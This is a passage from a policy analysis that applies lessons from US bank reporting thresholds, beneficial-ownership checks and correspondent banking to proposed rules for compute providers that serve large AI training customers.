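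The act suits investigators who already have a suspect. It fits badly with a standing duty to report any customer that crosses a threshold, because training a large model is not a crime and there may be no investigation. The act also has no general exception for a provider that merely finds a customer suspicious. Banks can file suspicious activity reports because Congress exempted reports required by federal law from its financial privacy act and separately protected banks from being sued over them. Congress has not passed equivalent provisions for reports on compute customers.

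The act's reach is open to some dispute. A landlord that leases a whole data center to one developer may not be serving "the public". Regional totals, such as those Heim and Egan proposed, probably do not count as records about a customer if nobody can work out from them who rented what.

The Commerce Department based its draft on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president demand records of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that power overrides the Stored Communications Act, and it would also be a poor basis for requiring reports on purely American customers. A new statute could settle both points by exempting specified reports from the Stored Communications Act and expressly covering domestic customers. It could also give those customers some of the notice and court review that the Right to Financial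 Privacy Act denies to companies.

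## Setting the level at which a report is due

A compute rule with a fixed threshold would work like the currency transaction report (CTR), which depends only on an amount. Whoever writes the rule would have to set the threshold, decide which transactions count toward it, and keep it up to date. The US has kept the same cash threshold since 1972, so its experience shows the effects of not updating one.

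### How the cash report works

Since 1987, banks have had to add together separate transactions by or for the same person when working out whether a customer has passed $10,000 in a day. If a restaurant's manager deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and its owner deposits $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank reports $11,000, provided it knows that both deposits are for the restaurant. Banks total deposits and withdrawals separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal would not lead to a report.

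The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that banks disagree about what the reporting rule requires. A report has to name the person at the counter as well as the account holder. One large bank therefore takes the names of people depositing as little as $500, in case later deposits push the day's total over the $10,000 limit. Three others take no names for deposits below $10,000.

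Banks may exempt some customers, including other banks, government bodies and companies listed on the main stock exchanges. They can also exempt an ordinary business that handles a lot of cash, but they must file a form, review the case every year, and check that no more than half its revenue comes from activities such as gambling or selling cars. Large banks told GAO that they seldom grant such exemptions, because an exemption costs more than filing the reports and carries more risk of a compliance failure. A compute rule that exempted weather forecasters, for example, would have the same problem if proving that they qualified took more work than reporting.

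### What police do with the reports

GAO analyzed the 167 million CTRs that firms filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, along with records of which ones law enforcement agencies had accessed. It also surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 197 replied.

Over the ten years, agencies accessed about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's portal. The figure was only 7.6% for reports from 2014, which had been available for nine years. Some agencies also keep their own copies of the database, but the 2023 figure was still below 3% when access through most of those copies was included. These counts are rough because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read a report's summary in a list of search results without the access being recorded.

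Inflation explains part of the volume of reports. In 2023 dollars, the 1972 threshold would be about $72,880. GAO calculated that indexing the threshold to inflation would have reduced filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023.

Few of the reports are accessed, but the rest may still be useful, because police mostly search the database for the name of someone they already suspect, and nobody knows in advance which names will come up. In the survey, 91% of agencies called currency transaction reports important to their work, and 76% expected a higher threshold to hurt that work. But 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports.

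The size of a transaction is also a weak guide to whether agencies will access a report. In 2023 they accessed 3.4% of the reports on sums over $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller sums. The type of firm made more difference, as agencies accessed nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, but less than 3% of those from banks. A higher threshold would therefore reduce the number of reports but do little to separate useful reports from useless ones.

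Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) objected to the Government Accountability Office's suggestion that the threshold could safely rise. They rely on figures like those in the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). In about two-thirds of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had at least one currency transaction report (CTR). Among investigations based solely on a CTR, 67% or 74%, depending on the years counted, had a main suspect with at least one combined report below $20,000.

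Those small reports would disappear under a $20,000 threshold, but some of the suspects may have had larger reports too, so we can't tell from the figures how many investigations would have been lost. Few investigations start from a CTR. The IRS traced 11.7% of its 2025 investigations to a BSA filing, and 9.2% of those to a CTR, or about 1% of the total. If the higher threshold did serious harm, it would probably be by removing evidence from cases already under way.

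Two bills in Congress would raise the threshold to $30,000 within 180 days of becoming law. The Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* would then adjust it for inflation. The January 2026 text of the House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would have the Treasury update it every five years. The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50's page *STREAMLINE Act* (2025). Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

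### Staying under the limit

Structuring has been a crime since 1986, but the Supreme Court briefly made it hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment over $10,000, and lent him a car and driver to go around the local banks. He bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it, but not that the money came from a crime.

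The law against structuring, or splitting deposits to avoid a report, exposed people with lawful money to seizure. Bankers told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details sometimes split a deposit, and some small businesses did so just to save the bank paperwork. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and kept her deposits below $10,000 on her mother's advice. In 2013 the IRS took nearly $33,000 from her account through civil forfeiture, which requires no conviction, and later returned it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that the money appeared to come from a legal source in 91% of the structuring seizures it sampled. The IRS had by then stopped most such seizures, and in 2019 Congress limited them to cases where the money comes from crime or the structuring hides another crime.

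A compute rule would need an equivalent offense, and an honest developer could look guilty of it even more easily. Large developers rent from several providers at once to get enough chips or a better price, so a divided workload is poor evidence of evasion. The offense should require proof that the customer divided the work to avoid a report. It should not cover a developer that shrinks its training run to stay below the threshold, because that developer has done less computing, just as a person who deposits only $9,000 has deposited less cash.

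Splitting deposits can itself attract attention. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year from 2019 to 2023, and many investigators told GAO that the CTR is useful partly because criminals expose themselves by avoiding it. A bank can detect this avoidance when it can see all of the split deposits.

### Lowering the threshold in one place

FinCEN can temporarily lower the threshold in an area through a geographic targeting order. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised the threshold to $1,000. The latest order, described in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), covers transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and runs from September 2, 2026 to March 1, 2027.

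FinCEN dropped the counties in California and Arizona from that version and narrowed coverage in Texas and New Mexico to particular zip codes. California and Arizona are in the Ninth Circuit, which had upheld a block on the order in July.

A compute regulator could use such orders to collect more detail about a specific danger without burdening every provider. For example, it could lower the threshold for six months in a region where it suspected that smuggled chips were being rented out. The expiry date is useful because the agency must then decide whether the extra reports were worth having.

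### Twelve million TPP

A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 already sets one threshold for rented computing. The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

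The Commerce Department had previously said, in 2009 and again in 2014, that this kind of rental was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue the service.

The rule has a version of the bank's duty to add up transactions, because its limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones combined. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's chips over three connected buildings. The control also applies after export, so a data center that later switches its chips from local customers to Chinese ones may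 need a license at that point.

Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold converts as follows:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H100s at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758
- Combined top speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second
- Actual speed at 34% of the maximum: about 2.55 × 10^17 operations per second, or 2.2 × 10^22 a day

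The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the same limit. At 34% of top speed, a cluster exactly at the limit would need these times:

| Operations | With 16-bit arithmetic | With 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^23 (roughly the largest Llama 2 model) | 41 days | 20 days |
| 10^25 | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 10^26 | 12.4 years | 6.2 years |

The last column is shorter because the chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. TPP stays the same, since the doubled speed is multiplied by half the bit length.

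The export threshold is very low compared with the Biden order's 10^26 operations. The start-up that rented 1,000 H100s stayed far below the order's threshold, but its chips amount to 15.8 million TPP, so the export rule would apply if the start-up were Chinese. A low limit suits an export control meant to keep computing away from particular companies. If every provider had to report every customer of that size, regulators would get far more names, most of little interest.

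TPP is also a rate, while the thresholds for training runs, such as 10^26 operations, are totals. A provider can check a rate on the day a customer signs the contract, but it has to track a total for months. However, a customer can stay below a rate limit by using fewer chips for longer. A developer running 700 H100s for 15 months, for example, could do more than 9 × 10^24 operations without exceeding the limit.

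### One training run at four providers

Suppose a law requires a compute provider to report any customer that uses 10^26 operations, with the early warnings at 50% and 80% that Egan and Heim proposed. A developer needs about 38,000 H100s to train a model with that many operations in 90 days. If it rents 9,500 from each of four providers, each provider counts 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is 25% of the threshold and too few to trigger the first warning.

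The developer would face a technical drawback, because the chips would have to exchange results between distant data centers, over connections much slower than those inside a single data center. Researchers have developed methods that let chips exchange results far less often, but a developer using them may still lose some efficiency.

Splitting the run in time avoids most of this difficulty. The developer rents all 38,000 chips from the first provider for about 22 days, saves the partly trained model, copies it to the second provider and continues training there. A saved model with a trillion parameters might take up 16 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under four hours. The totals at the four providers are the same as before.

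Requiring each provider to combine a customer's accounts, including those of its subsidiaries, would stop the cruder forms of splitting but not this one. Regulators could catch it by pooling the providers' records. They could also add a limit on capacity. Each share of 9,500 H100s comes to about 150 million TPP, more than twelve times the export threshold of 12 million. To keep every share below that threshold, the developer would need about 50 providers.

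### Two kinds of drift

When a cash threshold stays fixed, inflation makes transactions of smaller and smaller real value reportable. Better training methods have the opposite effect on a fixed compute threshold, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations and so stay below it.

Algorithmic progress makes a compute threshold outdated much faster than inflation does a dollar threshold. Prices rose by about 4% a year between 1972 and 2023, reducing the real value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of 7.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts scores from many tests of AI models on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 7.3 in about 13 months.

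If the estimate held throughout, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would have taken about 5 × 10^23 three years later. The start-up's 1,000 chips could do that in 16 days. The estimate is an average projected over several years, and individual abilities may improve faster or slower. Some small models also owe their quality to training on the outputs of larger models, which had to be trained first.

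A rule based on single training runs above 10^26 operations would already have missed some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing these models took, so a regulator could not have relied on public estimates to notice that the rule was missing them.

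A threshold on a customer's total use would have stayed useful for longer with the largest developers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could pass 10^26 operations in about two days at 34% of top speed. A threshold on total use would still miss companies that reach last year's abilities with a fraction of last year's computing.

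How the threshold should change depends on its purpose. If the government wants to know who is building the most powerful models, it may be able to keep the threshold where it is, or even raise it as leading developers use more computing. If it worries about a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, it has to lower the threshold every year as that ability takes less computing to achieve, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

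### Keeping the number current

Indexing a cash threshold to inflation works well because the government publishes a consumer price index every month. No official index of algorithmic progress exists, and leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Automatically dividing the compute threshold by six every year would also multiply the number of customers who must be reported, whether or not the models they could build were dangerous.

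Regulators could instead review the threshold on fixed dates, but the CTR shows how easily they can miss a deadline. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure by regulation, so it has always been able to change it without a new law. FinCEN studied the question in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required a review by January 2022, but GAO reported that the Treasury had still not delivered it in July 2024.

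The Commerce Department tried planning ahead for compute in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide export rule with limits measured in total processing performance (TPP). It gave companies a three-year outlook but declined to set the later allocations. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the department cited changes in security needs and in the AI industry as the reason. The next administration announced within four months that it would not enforce the rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI only requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, which include a threshold of 10^26 operations.

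A review date would have more force if missing it had a consequence. The threshold could expire, as a targeting order does, or move to a default value written into the law. Since a compute threshold weakens as training needs less compute, the default should be lower, which would give the industry a reason to press for the review.

Several triggers are less likely to all fail than a single trigger is. Banks already use more than one, so a transaction too small for a CTR can still lead to a SAR. The Biden order combined its threshold of 10^26 operations with one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required reports on clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The table below applies four possible triggers to the examples above, with each provider counting only its own customers.

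| Trigger | Start-up with 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 10^26 run at one provider | The same run at four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 10^26 operations | No report | Report | No report |
| Total of 5 × 10^23 operations | Report | Report | Report |
| Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | No report | No report | No report |
| Capacity of 12 million TPP | Report | Report | Report |

The two low triggers detect the divided run, but they also flag the start-up and every customer like it. The burden would be tolerable if crossing a low trigger led only to an identity check and an entry in the provider's records, while a full report to the government required a high total or another reason for concern, such as unexplained funding.

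## Finding out who really owns the customer

A threshold picks out the customers worth checking, but the provider still has to find out who they are. This is hard when the customer is a company, because it may belong to a chain of other companies whose ultimate owner lives in a distant country. Anyone can set up a shell company, which has no business of its own, in a few days for as little as a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding shares in other firms.

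### What a bank does

When a company asks a US bank for an account, the bank goes through five steps:

1. Collect identifying data. The bank takes the company's name, address and taxpayer number.
2. Verify the data. The bank compares them with documents, such as a certificate of incorporation, or with databases, such as a state's company records.
3. Find the beneficial owners. The company must name every person who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. The bank then verifies each person's identity. There are never more than five names, since at most four people can own 25% each.
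4. Screen the names. The bank compares the company and the people behind it with the government's sanctions lists.
5. Refresh the information. Until February 2026, a bank had to repeat the ownership step whenever an existing customer opened another account. FinCEN now lets banks do it once per customer and update the answers only when risk or new information warrants, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, explains.

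The third step has a large gap. The bank verifies that the named people exist, but it is allowed to take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it. A fraudster can name his cousin as the owner and hand over the cousin's real passport.

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to make the February change permanent. It estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers, according to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. Collecting the same information from the same customer again has little value, as Gutierrez, Leotta and colleagues (2026) argue in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*. A compute rule should also avoid requiring ownership information every time a customer opens an account, because a developer may open a separate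 cloud account for each project.

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that Congress ordered a revision of the due-diligence rule in 2020, but that two of the proposed changes come from a 2026 executive order on illegal immigration. Under the proposal, banks could no longer identify beneficial owners by the taxpayer numbers that the IRS issues to people without Social Security numbers. FinCEN would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work when other risk factors justify it. Gutierrez and colleagues advise banks to be careful, since Congress, the states or a later administration may ask why they collected this information and whether it helped immigration enforcement. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

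### Staying below 25%

A company can keep its owners out of the bank's file without lying. If five partners own 20% each, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, so the bank records only the person who runs the company, who may be an employee.

A chain of companies has a similar effect. Suppose that a woman owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the customer. Banks normally multiply the stakes along a chain:

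- 50% × 40% = 20%

She does not have to appear. If she also held 5% of the customer directly, the bank would add the two stakes and reach 25%.

Multiplication can hide someone who has full control. Suppose that she owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of another, which owns 60% of the customer:

- 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6%

She can outvote the other shareholders at every level, yet her share of the customer is below the limit. American sanctions law handles this better because it blocks any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half, and it applies that test at each level. If the woman were under sanctions, her 60% stake would block the top company, whose 60% stake would block the next, and so on down to the customer. A compute rule could trace ownership the same way. This method would still miss her in the chain with the 40% stake, unless other sanctioned owners brought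 the total to at least half.

### Asking for an anonymous company

International standards require countries to ensure that authorities can find out who is behind a company. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether formation agents, the businesses that set up companies for customers, ask for proof of identity. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep the matter confidential, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

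Of the agents' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. Agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain followed the rules less often than agents in poorer countries, and significantly less often than agents in tax havens.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so they could compare each version's effect with that of a low-risk inquiry:

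| Version of the email | Effect compared with the low-risk inquiry |
|---|---|
| The customer works in government procurement and comes from a very corrupt country | Fewer replies, but the agents who replied were also less likely to ask for certified documents |
| The customer has possible links to terrorism | Fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies, but also fewer requests for documents |
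| The email mentions the international rules, in some cases with the penalties | No improvement |
| The customer offers to pay extra to avoid the rules | Far fewer requests for certified documents |

One agent told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

The percentages describe only replies to an inquiry, and some agents might still have asked for documents before completing a sale. Others may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious, and the figures do not count that as compliance. But neither problem explains why agents were less careful when offered more money.

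The better results in tax havens suggest that regulation can work. Rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to tighten their laws, while the United States did not license formation agents at all. Several countries that did regulate agents had nearly perfect records. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that agents in tax havens responded to reminders of international law, while agents elsewhere did not.

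The rules have since become stricter, but compliance has not clearly improved. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, sending 5,400 inquiries to a larger pool of agents. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results in which compliance had not risen and may have fallen. A duty to identify customers seems to have little effect where nobody checks that the seller carries it out. Compute providers, like formation agents, can lose a sale by asking hard questions.

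### The American ownership register

Congress tried to give investigators another way to find owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most companies to report their beneficial owners to a nonpublic FinCEN database. FinCEN expected the requirement to cover about 32.6 million entities, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. Reporting began on January 1, 2024, but small businesses challenged the act as unconstitutional, and federal judges halted its enforcement nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025.

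By March 2025 FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies. It then exempted all American companies from reporting, along with Americans who own foreign companies. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that the exemption covers more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information it held on Americans. It has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the exempt companies' reports.

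Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would free millions of law-abiding business owners from a burdensome requirement without harming national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN cited privacy and information security as its reasons for the deletion, which many business owners had requested.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), they argue that FinCEN has no power to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping law and deprive police of evidence. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. In May, GAO had recommended that the Treasury address the risks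 from the exemptions, noting that state filings may name a company's managers but not its real owners. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

The FATF's rating of the United States on company ownership rose and fell with the register. In March 2024, three months after reporting began, the FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating from "non compliant" to "largely compliant". The next full evaluation (FATF 2026), based on a visit in March 2026, lowered it to "partially compliant". These ratings mainly concern the laws in place. The FATF also rated the effectiveness of US measures on ownership as low in 2026, as it had in 2016.

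According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year now have to report their owners, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million entities. FinCEN does not check the information they submit. FATF's evaluators accepted that American investigators can find a company's owners in complex cases, but scattered records and slow access keep them from doing so systematically.

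The Treasury's concern about the burden is reasonable, since most of the 32 million entities were harmless small businesses. A criminal could also have submitted false information, which the register did not check. But a false entry can still help an investigator, for example when the same name or address appears behind several companies. The register ran too briefly, and with too many interruptions, to show how often false entries would have helped.

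American Banker (2026) described the end of the ownership regime as the loss of a tool for banks, which could have used the register to test what customers tell them. Compute providers could not have used it even at its fullest, because the act opened it only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to financial firms that must check their customers.

### European registers

European Union rules required member countries to let the public see who owned companies until the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement in November 2022 for intruding too far on privacy. People outside government and the regulated professions now have to show a "legitimate" interest to see this information, and WealthBriefing points out that the meaning of this phrase is open to question.

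Banks kept their access because they need it to meet their legal duty to check customers. A law on compute could likewise name providers as authorized users. Otherwise, a provider checking a customer's French parent company would have to persuade French officials that it had a legitimate interest, then do the same in every other country in the ownership chain.

### Choosing a test for compute customers

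The export rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent company are. No American register shows a provider who that parent is, so the provider has to rely on what the customer supplies, foreign registers where they are open, and commercial databases compiled largely from register filings.

A rule could instead be based on who owns a large share of the company or who controls it. The table applies these tests to four imaginary customers, all registered in Singapore, to show which of them each test would identify as Chinese.

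| Customer | A person who owns at least 25% | Control | Headquarters | Ultimate parent company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary, run from Singapore, of a Shanghai company that one Chinese founder owns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five Chinese investors own 20% each and run it from Singapore | No | If they act together | No | No |
| A Chinese founder in Singapore has 20% of the shares but most of the votes | No | Yes | No | No |
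| American funds own and control it, but its managers work in Beijing | No | No | Yes | No |

An ownership test gives a definite answer, so two providers with the same facts should agree. But customers can arrange their shares to stay below the limit. Adding together all stakes held from the same country, as sanctions law does with the stakes of sanctioned people, would bring the five investors to 100%.

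A headquarters test is the easiest to apply and probably the easiest to evade, because a company can move its registered office while its managers stay where they are. The rule should therefore specify whether the registered address or the managers' place of work counts. A test based on the parent company is harder to evade this way. But on a plain reading it covers only owners that are companies, so it may miss a Chinese citizen who owns the Singapore firm personally.

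A control test comes closest to what the government wants to know, but it requires judgment. The provider would have to read the customer's shareholder agreements to see who can appoint directors, and ask whether a lender or a dominant client can dictate what the customer does. The provider could still miss a private side agreement. A sensible rule would use ownership and headquarters to settle the easy cases and require a closer look at control for the largest customers.

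### Forged documents

AI has made it cheaper to forge the documents that all of these tests depend on. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that the website OnlyFake was selling realistic pictures of identity documents for $15, and that a 404 Media reporter had used one to pass the identity check of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. That November, FinCEN warned banks about criminals using AI-generated documents, photographs and videos to open accounts.

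A compute provider can defend itself by getting information from the issuer rather than from the customer. For example, it can order a company's certificate directly from the registry, and it can read the chip in a passport, which carries a digital signature from the issuing government that a picture of the passport lacks. For a contract worth millions of dollars, the provider can also insist on meeting the directors at their offices. None of this exposes a willing front man who presents his own genuine passport, so the provider also has to ask where the customer's money comes from.

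### Whether large customers are few enough to investigate

The failures in company formation may matter less for compute because few customers rent at the largest scale. Heim and colleagues similarly expect their proposals to have limited effects on competition, because they would apply only to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The FATF also found that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, which suggests that thorough checks can succeed without a register.

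A full investigation of a customer's ownership would cost little compared with what the largest customers spend on compute. Suppose it costs $100,000. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 38,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $205 million, so the investigation would add 0.05%. Renting 758 H100s, the number at the export threshold, for 30 days costs about $1.4 million, so the investigation would add about 7%. Full investigations therefore suit a high threshold, and customers who cross only a low one need a cheaper check.

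A compute provider has more bargaining power than a police officer tracing a shell company after the fact, because it can refuse to switch on the chips until the customer produces its shareholder agreements and explains its funding. But the provider wants the sale, so the regulator should review the largest cases itself or appoint investigators whose pay does not depend on whether the sale goes through.

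A large customer can also pose as many small ones. A developer could set up 50 companies with different front men as owners and have each rent 750 H100s. No single company would reach the export threshold, but together they would have 37,500 chips, nearly enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A provider can add up their use only if it knows they belong together, so it needs at least a basic ownership check on customers well below the level at which it would pay for a full investigation. Matching directors, addresses and sources of payment across those customers would cost little and might reveal that several share an owner.

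## Customers who resell access to others

A provider that has traced a customer's owners may still not know who is using the chips, because some customers rent computing power to resell it. Banks have long dealt with this problem, since small banks routinely use accounts at larger ones to access foreign currencies.

### One payment through New York

Suppose a furniture maker in Moldova owes $80,000 to a supplier of woodworking machines in Ohio. Its bank is small and has no American branch, but it holds a dollar account at a large bank in New York. This is a correspondent account, meaning an account that one bank holds at another in order to serve its own customers there. The payment takes four steps:

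1. The furniture maker asks its bank to pay the supplier, and the bank takes the money from the furniture maker's account.
2. The Moldovan bank instructs the New York bank to pay $80,000 to the supplier's bank.
3. The New York bank deducts $80,000 from the Moldovan bank's account and sends it to the bank in Ohio.
4. The Ohio bank credits the supplier.

The New York bank's customer is the Moldovan bank, whose license and owners it has checked. It has never dealt with the furniture maker. It usually sees the furniture maker's name in the instruction, because the travel rule requires banks to send the payer's identity with a transfer. But it can't tell from a name whether the company makes furniture or exists only on paper.

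If an even smaller bank keeps its dollars at the Moldovan bank, its customers reach New York through two intermediaries, and the New York bank may not know that the smaller bank exists. This is nested access, in which parties unknown to a provider use its service through an intermediary's account. Some foreign banks also offer payable-through accounts, which let their customers use the New York account directly, for example by writing checks on it.

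### What the New York bank has to check

Three sections of the USA PATRIOT Act govern correspondent accounts:

- **Section 311** lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or country as a "primary money laundering concern". It can then make American banks collect more information about the target's dealings, or forbid them to keep correspondent accounts for it. In February 2018 FinCEN merely proposed such a ban on ABLV, a Latvian bank, and ABLV collapsed within two weeks.
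- **Section 312** requires American banks to investigate every foreign bank for which they keep a correspondent account. For the riskiest ones, they must also find out whether the foreign bank keeps such accounts for other foreign banks.
- **Section 313** bans accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country and do not belong to a supervised banking group. American banks must also take reasonable steps to keep shell banks from getting in through another foreign bank's account.

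Section 319 also lets the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena records held abroad by a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena, they can order the American bank to close the account within 10 business days.

Many banks collect the information they need with a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. The foreign bank answers more than 100 questions about itself, on topics including ownership, products, staff training, shell banks and nested access.

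The New York bank does not have to investigate the furniture maker. According to the FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), international standards do not require a bank to run identity checks on its customer's customers. Confusion about this had contributed to banks closing correspondent accounts, and the FATF feared that payments would move to channels with less oversight. Checking them all would also be an enormous task, because a large international bank may be a correspondent for thousands of others. If 1,000 foreign banks had 50,000 customers each, the New York bank would need files on 50 million people and companies, all of whom another bank should already have checked.

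The FATF expects the New York bank to do the following instead:

1. Verify who owns the foreign bank, and learn its reputation and how well its home country supervises it.
2. Ask what kinds of customers will use the account, for what, and in what volume, including any other banks behind it.
3. Assess the foreign bank's own AML controls, and confirm that somebody independent audits them. For a high-risk bank this may include a visit.
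4. Get senior management's approval before opening the account.
5. Monitor the payments. When one looks odd, ask the foreign bank about that payment and, if necessary, about the customer behind it, including its owners and the source of its money.

For payable-through accounts, the New York bank must also be able to identify the people using the account and satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them. In every case, the system depends on the foreign bank giving honest answers.

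### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

In 2007 Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a Finnish group that included a small Estonian bank, which it turned into a branch the next year. The branch profited from customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet countries. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned, counted about 10,000 such customers between 2007 and 2015. Roughly €200 billion flowed through the accounts of non-resident customers in that period.

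Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that also advises Danske on other matters, could not say how much of the money was criminal. By September 2018 its investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with the riskiest, and found the vast majority suspicious. The branch had reported 653 of its non-resident customers to the Estonian authorities.

Even Danske's head office in Copenhagen knew little about these customers. The branch had its own computer system, which Danske planned to replace, but it dropped the plan in 2008 because of the expense. Many customer files were in Estonian or Russian. Some of the customers moved money for clients of their own. In October 2013 a branch memo proposed using Russian bonds to help ten of these customers get their clients' money out of Russia faster. According to the memo, the branch did not fully know who those clients were. An earlier draft added that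 the method could therefore be used for money laundering, but a branch manager had those words removed.

Non-resident customers of Danske Bank's Estonian branch wanted dollars, so the branch needed correspondent accounts. It sent $160 billion through American banks for these customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The American banks saw the payments, often in the names of shell companies, and asked Danske about its customers and controls. From February 2014 at the latest, Danske knew that its answers were false.

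Some correspondents noticed a problem. JPMorgan stopped handling the branch's payments in July 2013 because of concerns about the non-resident customers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Graphic News. Bank of America took its place. Deutsche Bank left in August 2015, after identifying ten customers involved in suspicious behavior. A correspondent could therefore learn something from payments alone, but when one left, the branch could send payments through another. Bruun & Hjejle found that the branch properly wound the business down only in the second half of 2015, after losing its last dollar correspondent and under pressure from the Estonian supervisor.

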